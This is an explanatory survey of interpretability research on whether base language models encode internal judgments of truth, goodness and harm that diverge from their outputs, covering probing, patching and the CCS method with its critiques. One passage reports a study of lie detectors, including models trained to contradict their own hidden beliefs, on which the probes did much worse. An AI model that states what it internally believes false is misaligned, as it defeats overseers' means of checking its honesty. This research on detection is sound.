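# Do base language models encode judgments of truth, goodness and harm that differ from what they generate?

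## What a base model is, and how a judgment inside it could be found

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers make chat assistants by training base models further. The initial training rewards accurate prediction, not judging whether a sentence is true, an act is wrong or an answer is good. Researchers still look for such judgments inside base models because they would have two uses. People could compare them with what the model writes and catch cases where the two differ. They could also use the judgments in place of human ratings to train a model.

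One objection to looking for judgments in a base model is that a system built to predict sequences cannot hold anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, and people still have many accurate beliefs about the world because accuracy helps them survive and reproduce. A next-token predictor might track truth for a similar reason. This argument shows only that tracking truth is possible, and there are several competing views about what models actually learn in pretraining.

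### From text to the next token

Take a forum post that opens "The moon landings were staged, and here is how we know." The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at each token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network transforms the result. Both steps add to the vector and leave the old contents in place, so that after layer ℓ

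h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (what attention adds) + (what the network adds).

This vector is the hidden state, and there is one for every token after every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, describes it as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to. A component may write something there that no later component reads.

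The prediction comes from a single hidden state, the one at the last token after the last layer. For every token v in its vocabulary the model has a fixed vector u_v. Multiplying u_v with the hidden state h, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token's score, or logit. The probabilities follow from the logits:

P(v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

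During pretraining, a base model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The web contains both conspiracy posts and articles that debunk them, and a good predictor has to do well on both. So a base model will probably continue the post above in the same vein, with something about shadows and a waving flag. That continuation would be a good prediction whether or not anything inside the model marks the claim as false.

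Post-training uses demonstrations, preferences or reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant. The assistant answers a question, where the base model might have continued with more questions. Post-training also exposes the model to many human opinions about what is true, decent and helpful, so a judgment found inside an assistant may come from pretraining or post-training. Only an experiment on the base model can show which.

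### Three things that go by the name of output

Suppose we give the same base model a different text to complete, "Claim: the moon landings were staged. True or false? Answer:", and it assigns a probability of 50% to "false" and 20% to "true" (the numbers are invented). Whether the model's output has endorsed or rejected the claim depends on which of three things people mean by "output".

One is the text that the model samples, which in the forum setting is the conspiracy post. A sample is a single draw, and a second draw might produce a reply that mocks the first.

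A base model's generative behavior consists of the text it samples and the probabilities it gives to texts, whether or not it ever writes them. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Long texts are therefore improbable whatever they say, so researchers often take the geometric mean per token. The probability also depends heavily on context. For example, "the landings were staged" is likely after the forum opening but unlikely in an encyclopedia. Wording matters too, because probability is divided among all the ways of expressing the same thought.

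The last is the verdict, the answer the model gives when the prompt asks for an evaluation. Here the verdict is "false". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) distinguished all three in *Inside-Out*, a study of factual questions in instruction-tuned models. They sampled up to a thousand answers per question, computed the probability of each, and measured the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

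A verdict is still next-token prediction, and the arithmetic is worth a look. Dividing the probability of "false" by that of "true" cancels the sum in the formula above, which leaves

log [P(false) / P(true)] = (u_false − u_true) · h.

With the invented numbers, this margin is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the model may answer only "true" or "false", its verdict is the sign of the margin. The sign discards the margin's size, so a constant bias toward one word can hide the differences between claims. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports this in a small post-trained model that answered YES to all 1,200 questions, although its margin still ranked most valid conclusions above invalid ones. The verdict also depends on the kind of text in which the question usually appears. Text that asks "True or false?" about the moon landings usually comes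 from quizzes and fact-checks, where the usual answer is "false", and a model could learn that pattern without encoding any further judgment about the landings.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe does the same arithmetic as the margin formula, a dot product between a hidden state and a direction, but its direction is found by a researcher rather than fixed by the model's training. To build a probe for truth, the researcher runs sentences that people have labeled true or false through the model, saves the hidden state h at the last token after a chosen layer, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. A cruder method subtracts the average hidden state of the false sentences from that of the true ones and uses the difference as the direction. The researcher then tests how well the probe ranks sentences that were not used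 to fit it, usually with AUROC, the chance that a random true sentence scores above a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they noted that probes "only measure the level of linear separability" of what a layer contains. A high score shows that the information can be read from the layer, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can even create a pattern that wasn't there, so careful researchers fit a second probe to random labels and compare the two accuracies. A linear probe that finds nothing may also have missed something. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones did.

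In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv. If a push along the supposed truth direction changes the verdict on the moon landings from "false" to "true", the direction has some causal influence on the verdict. How it has that influence is less clear. Barez and colleagues warn that the push may change several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A direction that detects a property well may also be poor for steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found this for deception in one instruction-tuned model, where the fitting method that produced the better detector had a weaker steering effect.

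Ablation removes a direction or a component from the model's computation. To remove a direction w, the researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state h that lies along it, leaving h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w. To remove a component such as an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), the researcher sets its output to zero or to its average. If the model can then no longer sort true claims from false ones, either it needed the removed part or the removal damaged something else. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup" components that become active when another one fails, and cite a case where they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

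Activation patching is more selective, because it copies a component's activity from one prompt into another. For example, the two prompts might be "The moon landings were televised. True or false?" and "The moon landings were staged. True or false?". The researcher runs the first prompt, saves the output of one attention head, then runs the second prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the margin moves toward "true", that head carries some of the difference between the two claims. Whatever the prompts share, such as language, topic and question format, stays fixed.

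Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient for the right answer, while spoiling it tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case. Suppose the model gets the answer right only if components A and B both work. Restoring A alone in a run that otherwise goes wrong will not fix the answer, but spoiling A in a good run will break it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A will fix the answer and spoiling A alone will not break it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that using a different metric, or corrupting the prompt in a different way, can also change the conclusion.

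Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. An autoencoder learns a large set of vectors, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Someone then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and names it, perhaps "conspiracy theories" or "debunked claims". This is a good way to find things that nobody thought to look for, but the names are guesses and the features are not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. A feature can also miss cases that fit its name. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature is active instead.

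*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks kinds of evidence by the claims they can support. Observation, which includes probing, supports claims of association. Interventions such as ablation and patching support claims about an edit's effect over the set of prompts tested. Researchers mostly cannot check what the model would have done on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody ran.

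### Four tests of rising strength

The claim that a model represents truth can be weak or strong, depending on what counts as a representation. In machine learning, people often call any internal state a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. With some changes, these conditions and those of Herrmann and Levinstein give four tests for an evaluative representation, an internal state that tracks how true, good, harmful or preferable something is.

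1. The reading test: the property can be read from the hidden state, on examples that played no part in building the probe.
2. The use test: the model draws on that information, so that changing it changes what the model does.
3. The disagreement test: the internal reading can differ from the output.
4. The standard test: the state tracks the property itself and not something that usually goes along with it.

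Passing the reading test is common, but it shows less than passing the other tests. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, cautioned that the implications of a successful probe are less clear than they seem.

The use test is easy to apply to grammar. If we change the internal state for "People" from plural to singular, the next word should shift from "are" to "is". The test is harder to apply to truth, because a judgment of truth doesn't determine what the model will write. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs would be equally useful to a system that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, though the two would write opposite things. Most experiments therefore check whether an edit changes the model's verdict on whether a statement is true, which is a narrow kind of use. Even if editing along a direction flips a quiz answer from "false" to "true", the model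 may not use that direction when it writes forum posts.

The disagreement test could succeed because hidden states hold more than the next-token predictions reveal, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes in reviewing the probing literature. In the moon-landing example, the verdict already disagrees with the sampled text, and we can see this without examining the model's internals. A more demanding test compares the internal reading with everything observable from outside. Gekhman and colleagues pair correct answers with incorrect ones and count how often a given score ranks the correct one higher. They call knowledge "hidden" when a score computed from internal states ranks more of these pairs correctly than any score computed from the model's token probabilities. This comparison is still slightly uneven because the probe is trained on labeled examples and the raw probabilities are not,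 so part of any gap may come from the labels.

Disagreeing with the output is also different from meeting Harding's third condition, which requires that a state can be wrong about its subject. A state could be right or wrong about its subject whether or not it contradicts the output. Not all philosophers accept Harding's condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing.

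It is hardest to test whether a probe tracks truth or something that correlates with it. Researchers need settled, unambiguous claims to train and check a probe, and the true ones tend to share other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being true and easy to verify online, being true and widely believed in the West, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that scores "the moon landings were staged" as false could be responding to any of these, or just to the sound of a conspiracy theory. To tell which, researchers need claims for which these properties don't coincide with truth. For example, the claim that the CIA once gave people LSD without their knowledge sounds like a conspiracy theory but is true, and popular misconceptions are widely believed but false. Negations also help, because "the moon landings were not staged" keeps nearly all the words but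 reverses the truth value, and earlier truth probes failed on such sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein would also want the probe's reading to stay the same when a claim is rephrased, be logically consistent, and carry over from one subject to another.

Moral judgments raise the same difficulty. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) report that autoencoder features that looked moral responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt, in both base and instruction-tuned models. No finite set of examples can rule out every correlate, so a state passes the standard test only to a degree. The four tests are also not strictly nested. For example, a direction for "sounds like a crank" could easily pass the use test but fail the standard test outright.

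### Four properties, four standards

Judgments of truth, moral goodness, harm and answer quality are all evaluative because they concern whether something meets a standard. They differ in what is judged and in who can say whether it meets the standard.

Truth is a property of claims, and it depends on how the world is. People can look up the answer for many claims, which is why so much of the evidence concerns capitals and dates. Moral goodness is mainly a property of conduct. People disagree about it, so experiments have to rely on what most annotators say. Liga and colleagues distinguish moral standards from related standards of prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. For example, skipping a safety check is unwise by the standards of prudence, and interrupting a speaker is rude by those of etiquette. Harm is an effect on someone, and it is partly a matter of fact. It can occur when nobody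 is to blame, as in a flood, and accurate instructions can cause it. Answer quality is a property of a response to a request. It combines truth with relevance, clarity and tone, is usually judged by comparing responses, and depends on who is asking and why.

The moon-landing post's central claim is false, but an author who sincerely believes it has perhaps done nothing wrong, and the harm is probably slight. If the request was for a convincing example of the genre, the post may also be an excellent answer. A probe trained on "good" and "bad" texts might detect any of these properties, or a blend of them, and success in detecting one is weak evidence about the others.

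Answer quality is the property that post-training usually rewards, based on human labels. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rate them or pick the better of two. Nobody could rate every answer that training will produce, so engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. In the common version, it gives each answer a score r, and the fitting adjusts the scores until 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) matches how often people preferred answer a to answer b. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the policy's parameters toward answers that score well. The policy is therefore trained on a prediction of what raters would like, and raters can be fooled, hurried or wrong. In unsupervised elicitation, a score obtained from a base model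 without correct labels would replace those ratings.

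## Four views of what pretraining leaves in the model

A score taken from a base model can replace human ratings only if pretraining has left something in the model that can serve the same purpose. Researchers disagree about whether it has. Their positions fall roughly into four views, called here elicitation, simulation, probability and correlates, though few people hold any of them in a pure form.

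### Elicitation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the premise that pretrained models already have rich representations of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. Post-training should therefore not have to teach these concepts. They argue for the premise mainly through their results. Harry Law gives a more general argument in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), and the two together come to something like this:

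1. To predict text well, a model has to represent whatever the text depends on. The next word of an argument depends on the argument's logic, and the next word of a moral debate depends on how people reason about morals.
2. Human text depends on evaluation almost everywhere. An accusation calls for a reply, and an excuse admits a standard while pleading an exception to it.
3. A model can't learn what words mean without also learning such norms, because the meaning of words comes from their use.
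4. So by the end of pretraining, a good enough predictor has the concepts of correct, honest and helpful.
5. Post-training then selects among things the model already represents. A method that could find these concepts would be able to do the selecting without human labels.

Law calls what a base model inherits a "normative prior", meaning that the model has a stock of concepts and that its text should lean toward ordinary decent conduct unless a prompt steers it elsewhere. These are separate claims, as Law acknowledges, because a model could have an accurate concept of help without tending to help. Wen and colleagues need only the claim about concepts. An earlier forum post with nearly the same title, *Alignment By Default*, put the chance that decent conduct would arise by default at only about 10%.

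Law raises the objection that being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. The reply is that a simulator of human evaluation has still absorbed the structure that post-training works with. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that the model has the concepts, and gives up most of the claim about its conduct. Law also names two findings that would count against the view. One is that the framing of a prompt makes no difference to how far base models tend toward human behavior. The other is that post-training works just as well on a system that has never seen human data. The first is a weak test, because the simulation view also predicts that framing matters.

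A small experiment, *Are base models aligned by default?*, tested the claim about conduct on Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The experimenter supplied 28 scenarios and a list of verbs for each. A typical prompt describes a user who wants a phishing email and ends "I would choose to". The experimenter then compared the probabilities of refusing verbs, like "refuse", and complying verbs, like "write". The refusing verbs' share of the combined probability rose from 0.04 in the smallest model to 0.76 in the largest. But when the prompt read "As an immoral person, I would choose to", the largest model mostly favored the complying verbs, and the refusing verbs' share was 0.81 lower than with "As a moral person".

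The larger models do lean toward refusal, but a few words can undo this. They may lean this way only because the web now contains a lot of text in which AI assistants refuse such requests, and larger models are better at predicting how an assistant replies. The listed verbs also accounted for only about a fifth of the probability on the largest model's top 20 tokens. Most of the rest went to punctuation and words like "do" and "respond".

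### Simulation

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a model like GPT is a simulator, which plays out texts much as a physics engine plays out collisions. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* retells janus's example of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The model could have given the smart answer the first time, but the first prompt did not set up a text in which someone clever replies.

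Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea, with base models as their main subject. Their argument runs:

1. The pretraining corpus contains the words of people and fictional characters of every outlook, and a base model has to be able to continue any of them.
2. The best continuation is whatever the character implied by the context would write next.
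3. The context seldom settles on one character. The model's predictions therefore amount to a distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far, and this distribution narrows as the text grows.
4. Any judgment in the text belongs to a character that the context has picked out.
5. No further judgment belongs to the model itself. There is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

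Shanahan and colleagues support the third premise with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The model names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start could not do this. The model had only kept its answers consistent, and Shanahan and colleagues think it treats its own character in the same way.

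The analogy is less convincing for judgments of fact. The object in the game was never fixed, but the capital of France is, and nearly every character in the corpus would give the same answer. A model that has to write as a geography teacher, a liar and a confused tourist might work out the right answer once and then adjust it for each of them, which would give it a representation of truth that belongs to no character in particular. It might instead store each kind of character's beliefs separately. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on what the model represents explicitly, so their argument leaves both possibilities open.

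A shared answer is harder to identify in ethics. People who disagree about abortion, for example, are not all departing from a common verdict. But fictional villains usually know what other people would condemn, and a model has to track that to write them convincingly.

Anthropic's "Persona Selection Model", which a reader quoted in a comment on Law's essay at the Cosmos Institute, offers a more recent version of the view. According to the quoted passage, post-training draws out an archetype, a kind of character. Few fictional characters behave as an AI assistant ideally should, so Anthropic describes its constitution for the Claude models as partly an attempt to create a new archetype, and suggests adding such material to the pretraining data.

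### Probability

Both of those views look for an evaluation behind the model's predictions. On the probability view, the predictions are the evaluation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue for it from the theory of reinforcement learning:

1. Writing is a series of choices. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action.
2. If we watch a skilled agent make choices, we can infer a reward that would explain them. This is inverse reinforcement learning.
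3. Next-token prediction is imitation of human writers, and a model trained to imitate has in effect already made the inference. Its logit for a token can serve as an estimate of the token's long-run value, meaning the reward it brings now plus the reward that should follow.
4. A formula turns these long-run values back into a reward for each token.
5. So any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward model, and nobody needs to collect preferences to build one.

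Li and colleagues prove that a particular form of inverse reinforcement learning would produce this reward. The proof applies to both base models and models fine-tuned on demonstrations. An earlier paper, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), had already connected the standard training objective with inverse reinforcement learning.

Even if the proof is correct, the reward could have little to do with truth or goodness. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed agent chooses well, or nearly so. This is reasonable when the demonstrations are careful answers written for the purpose. In pretraining, however, the "experts" include the author of the moon-landing post. A reward that explains this author's choices will rate another paragraph about shadows and flags as a good choice in that context. The reward therefore measures how well a text matches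 what its kind of author would write, and it is not yet known how often that coincides with quality.

### Correlates

The last position is a doubt about evidence, and its main texts are by Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They argue roughly as follows:

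1. People can reliably label only settled claims, so a probe trained on their labels may find something that goes along with truth among such claims, such as sounding like Wikipedia, and miss truth itself.
2. Searching without labels for a logically consistent pattern lifts the restriction to settled claims, but many properties other than truth are just as consistent.
3. So a successful probe does not show that the model judges anything to be true.

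The second premise is a matter of elementary probability. A probe for truth should give a claim x and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. But for any property P whatever,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

If P is "most people believe it", a probe for "true and widely believed" passes the test as well as a probe for truth would. Farquhar and colleagues prove something stronger about the best-known method of this kind, which looks for a probe that is both consistent and confident. Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions is split into two groups in any way, such as by coin toss. A probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for questions in one group, and the reverse for the other. It would get a perfect score, because each pair adds up to 1 and every value is 0 or 1, but it would record only which group each question is in. The theorem shows that such probes exist, not that training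 will find them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that in practice training finds whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth.

Even an accurate probe might not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle and predicting the opposite, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could turn a model's hidden state into correct labels that don't match what the model believes.

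None of this shows that models lack judgments, and Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether they have them as an open empirical question. Better probes might settle it, but doubt remains. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors: two probes, one method based on the model's probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four were better at detecting lies induced by a prompt when the model was more capable. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 reasoning models, all post-trained, that had learned to contradict their own hidden beliefs. The probes and the probability method did much worse on these models. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had also used the written reasoning to verify what the models believed.

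### Conditions for calling a state a belief

Because a good probe may not be enough, Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The tests in the previous section are partly based on these conditions, but the conditions are more specific, and each addresses a different concern.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on subjects the model should have learned about. Attributing beliefs to a model is useful because true beliefs would help explain why it performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on falsehoods could have beliefs that are reasonable but wrong, but reasonableness is much harder to check. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for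 later. Accuracy can't be checked on questions such as whether people have free will, where one might most want to know what the model's state is.

Coherence means that the state should be roughly consistent, including across rewordings, and should extend to combinations of claims. If a method can read the model's belief that Paris is in France and its belief that Proust was French, it should also be able to read its belief that both are true. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd, but it is certainly odd or even. The coin-toss probe shows, though, that some kinds of consistency are very easy to achieve.

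Uniformity means that the same way of reading the model's internal state works for cities, numbers and job candidates alike. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they include this condition partly because it is useful to us. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would in some sense have beliefs, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction differed even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. Better tools might still find a uniform pattern where a single direction fails.

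Use means that the state helps to determine what the model writes, as a belief would. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining, that you want to stay dry, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we edit the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend the newspaper instead. This is a stricter test than changing the model's answer to a true-or-false question, because the model has to combine the edited belief with other information.

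The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold. They also don't say how stable a belief must be over time. This matters here because the simulation view predicts that the state will change when the context introduces a different character.

The conditions were written for truth, but three of them also apply to moral judgment without much trouble. A state that marks a theft as wrong shouldn't mark the same theft as fine when we reword the description, it should cover cruelty as well as theft, and it should affect the advice the model gives. Accuracy is harder to apply, because a state could match the annotators' labels perfectly and still be a belief about what people condemn rather than a judgment that it is wrong.

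### Which views fit together

Simulation and probability fit together easily. If the model keeps a distribution over characters c, the probability of a verdict is an average over them:

P(verdict | context) = Σ_c P(c | context) · P(verdict | c, context).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context leads a model to give 80% weight to a fact-checker character and 20% to a believer. The fact-checker would call the moon-landing claim "false" with probability 0.95, and the believer would do so with probability 0.05. The model then answers "false" with probability 0.77. On the probability view, 0.77 is the model's evaluation. On the simulation view, it is an opinion that neither character holds, and a different prompt would change the weights. Supporters of the two views can agree on all these numbers but disagree about whether 0.77 is a judgment.

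The elicitation and simulation views are compatible if training brings out a character. The "Persona Selection Model" combines them this way, with the model having learned the concepts and post-training selecting the character that applies them. Stronger versions of the two views conflict. If a base model has one judgment of truth that stays the same whoever is speaking, then that judgment is the model's own, and Shanahan and colleagues are wrong to say that it has no beliefs.

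The correlates view is compatible with all the others, since it concerns what probes can show. Farquhar and colleagues use the simulation view to support the correlates view. Features that represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Each such set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so a search for consistency could return any of them. Collin Burns, who helped develop the method they criticize, had suggested that there would be only a few such features, few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. Nobody has counted these features, although their number matters a great deal for unsupervised elicitation.

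### What each view predicts

The views differ on five questions. Some of the predictions below come from people who hold the views, and others follow from the views' premises.

| Question | Elicitation | Simulation | Probability | Correlates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the representation generalize? | Yes, wherever the concept is salient to the model | Across topics, but not across characters who disagree | It follows likelihood, even where likely and true differ | Only as far as the correlate does |
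| Is it specific to morality? | Yes, "wrong" has its own place among the model's concepts | It follows what the current character would condemn | No, one score covers everything | Probably not; tone or topic may explain it |
| Can it contradict behavior? | Yes, the model can know better than it writes | Yes, but the conflict is between characters | Hardly, since both come from the same probabilities | A probe can disagree with the output with no judgment behind it |
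| Does it work as a reward? | Yes, about as well as human labels | Yes, if the prompt picks a good judge | Yes, with no further training of a reward model | While the correlate and quality coincide |
| Does it survive hard data and training? | Yes, and better in larger models | Until the text brings in another character | Yes, if human text is close to optimal | No |

To separate elicitation from simulation, an experiment has to vary who is speaking and keep the claim fixed. A probe that works on claims about both cities and chemistry doesn't separate them, because most characters agree about both. The Qwen experiment did this for conduct. It also gave some reason to doubt that the model has a single moral concept, because the probability of refusing jumped at different model sizes for different requests. It jumped at 1.7 billion parameters for a request for fake citations and at 8 billion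 for one about doxxing, but never jumped for one about underage drinking.

Similarly, all four views are consistent with a model giving one answer in a quiz and contradicting it in a forum post. The probability view explains the contradiction by the difference in prompts. To support the elicitation view, an internal reading would have to stay the same while the output changes.

A reward's success is even weaker evidence of where the reward comes from, because a score that favors common, fluent answers will do well on any test in which the right answers are common and fluent. Wen and colleagues built a task that elicitation should fail, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, which has a base model label examples so that the labels fit together, did no better than guessing. That is reassuring, because the model had no information about the preference.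 It also means that the method can return only what is already salient to the model. In the blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the same researchers acknowledge that people still have to supply a task description or a constitution.

Reinforcement learning tests a score more severely than any fixed set of examples does. A score used to rank existing answers only has to be right about the kinds of answers that people or models usually write. During training, the policy can move to answers unlike any of those. If the score actually measures how much an answer sounds like an encyclopedia, training will sooner or later produce a false answer in that style.

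## Whether base models represent truth apart from what text tends to say

True sentences that are unlikely to appear in text are the most useful for separating truth from its correlates in a base model. Early work had few of these sentences, and the method that drew attention to the problem tried to avoid using labeled examples.

### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for answering yes-or-no questions. It relies on neither the model's output, which can repeat human mistakes, nor labels from people, who can miss those mistakes. CCS looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that satisfies two rules of logic: a claim and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be.

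A researcher builds a contrast pair by writing out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). The researcher then runs the model on both texts and saves the hidden state at the last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each one, then does the same for the "No" texts. This normalization gives the two groups the same average. If it works, the main difference left within a pair is that one answer is true and the other is false.

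A linear probe then turns each normalized state into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to minimize this loss, averaged over the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving both answers 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. To answer the question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and reads anything above 0.5 as "yes". Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

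The method still needs people to choose questions with two clear answers and write the prompts. The loss also does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading scored better on the test questions, which requires labels. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used the logic of conjunctions to make that choice without labels.

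Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including tests of sentiment, topic and common sense. They compared it with the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up half the time, and with a probe trained on correct labels. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Training | Verdict | CCS | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Next-token prediction only | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
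| T5 | Mainly filling gaps in text | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| RoBERTa | Filling gaps, then labeled sentence pairs | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | Filling gaps, then labeled sentence pairs | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| UnifiedQA | Further training on question answering | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | Further training on many tasks, including nine of the ten tested | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

Leaving out T0, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the models' verdicts 67.2%. CCS accuracy also varied about half as much across prompts. But this result, the best known in the area, is mostly about other kinds of model, since more than half of the average gain comes from T5 and GPT-J is the only base model in the table. On GPT-J, CCS was more accurate than the model's verdicts, but its accuracy was closer to chance than to that of the probe trained on labels. Bashkansky and colleagues likewise describe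 CCS as performing poorly on models that predict the next token.

In one experiment, each prompt began with wrongly answered questions, to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model stayed accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after), as if the model still represented the right answers internally. However, starting with correctly answered questions lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by about as much, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar opening rather than its false answers. CCS also stayed accurate only in the part of the network that processes the question; in the part that generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

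A simpler method that doesn't use the loss did almost as well, averaging 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two normalized states in each contrast pair, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most and splits them at zero. Burns and colleagues took this result as a sign that truth is salient in the hidden states. It could also mean that the logic in the loss contributes little, and that CCS finds whatever varies most.

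### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar and colleagues argue for the second interpretation. Their proof that even a coin toss satisfies CCS takes only two lines. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, with a value of 1 or 0, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

first term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

second term: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss can't be negative, so no probe does better than this one, which answers each question with h. The loss is zero for every choice of h, and truth is only one of them.

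A second theorem covers probes that fall short of a perfect score. For any CCS probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss, provided the second term of the loss is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike. The new probe replaces p with 1 − p for both texts in each pair where the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, which changes neither term of the corrected loss.

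A linear probe can't express every feature. When hidden states have thousands of dimensions, the probe could fit almost any split of a few hundred questions, but most such fits would fail on new questions.

Farquhar and colleagues looked for features more salient than truth, mainly in Chinchilla-70B, a base model from Google DeepMind. They tested whether CCS and two simpler methods could classify film reviews as positive or negative, and all three did well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the reviews perfectly by added word. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a direction for "Banana" alone would give them the same score and break the first rule. These probes must have found a direction for a combination,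 such as "Banana" together with "positive".

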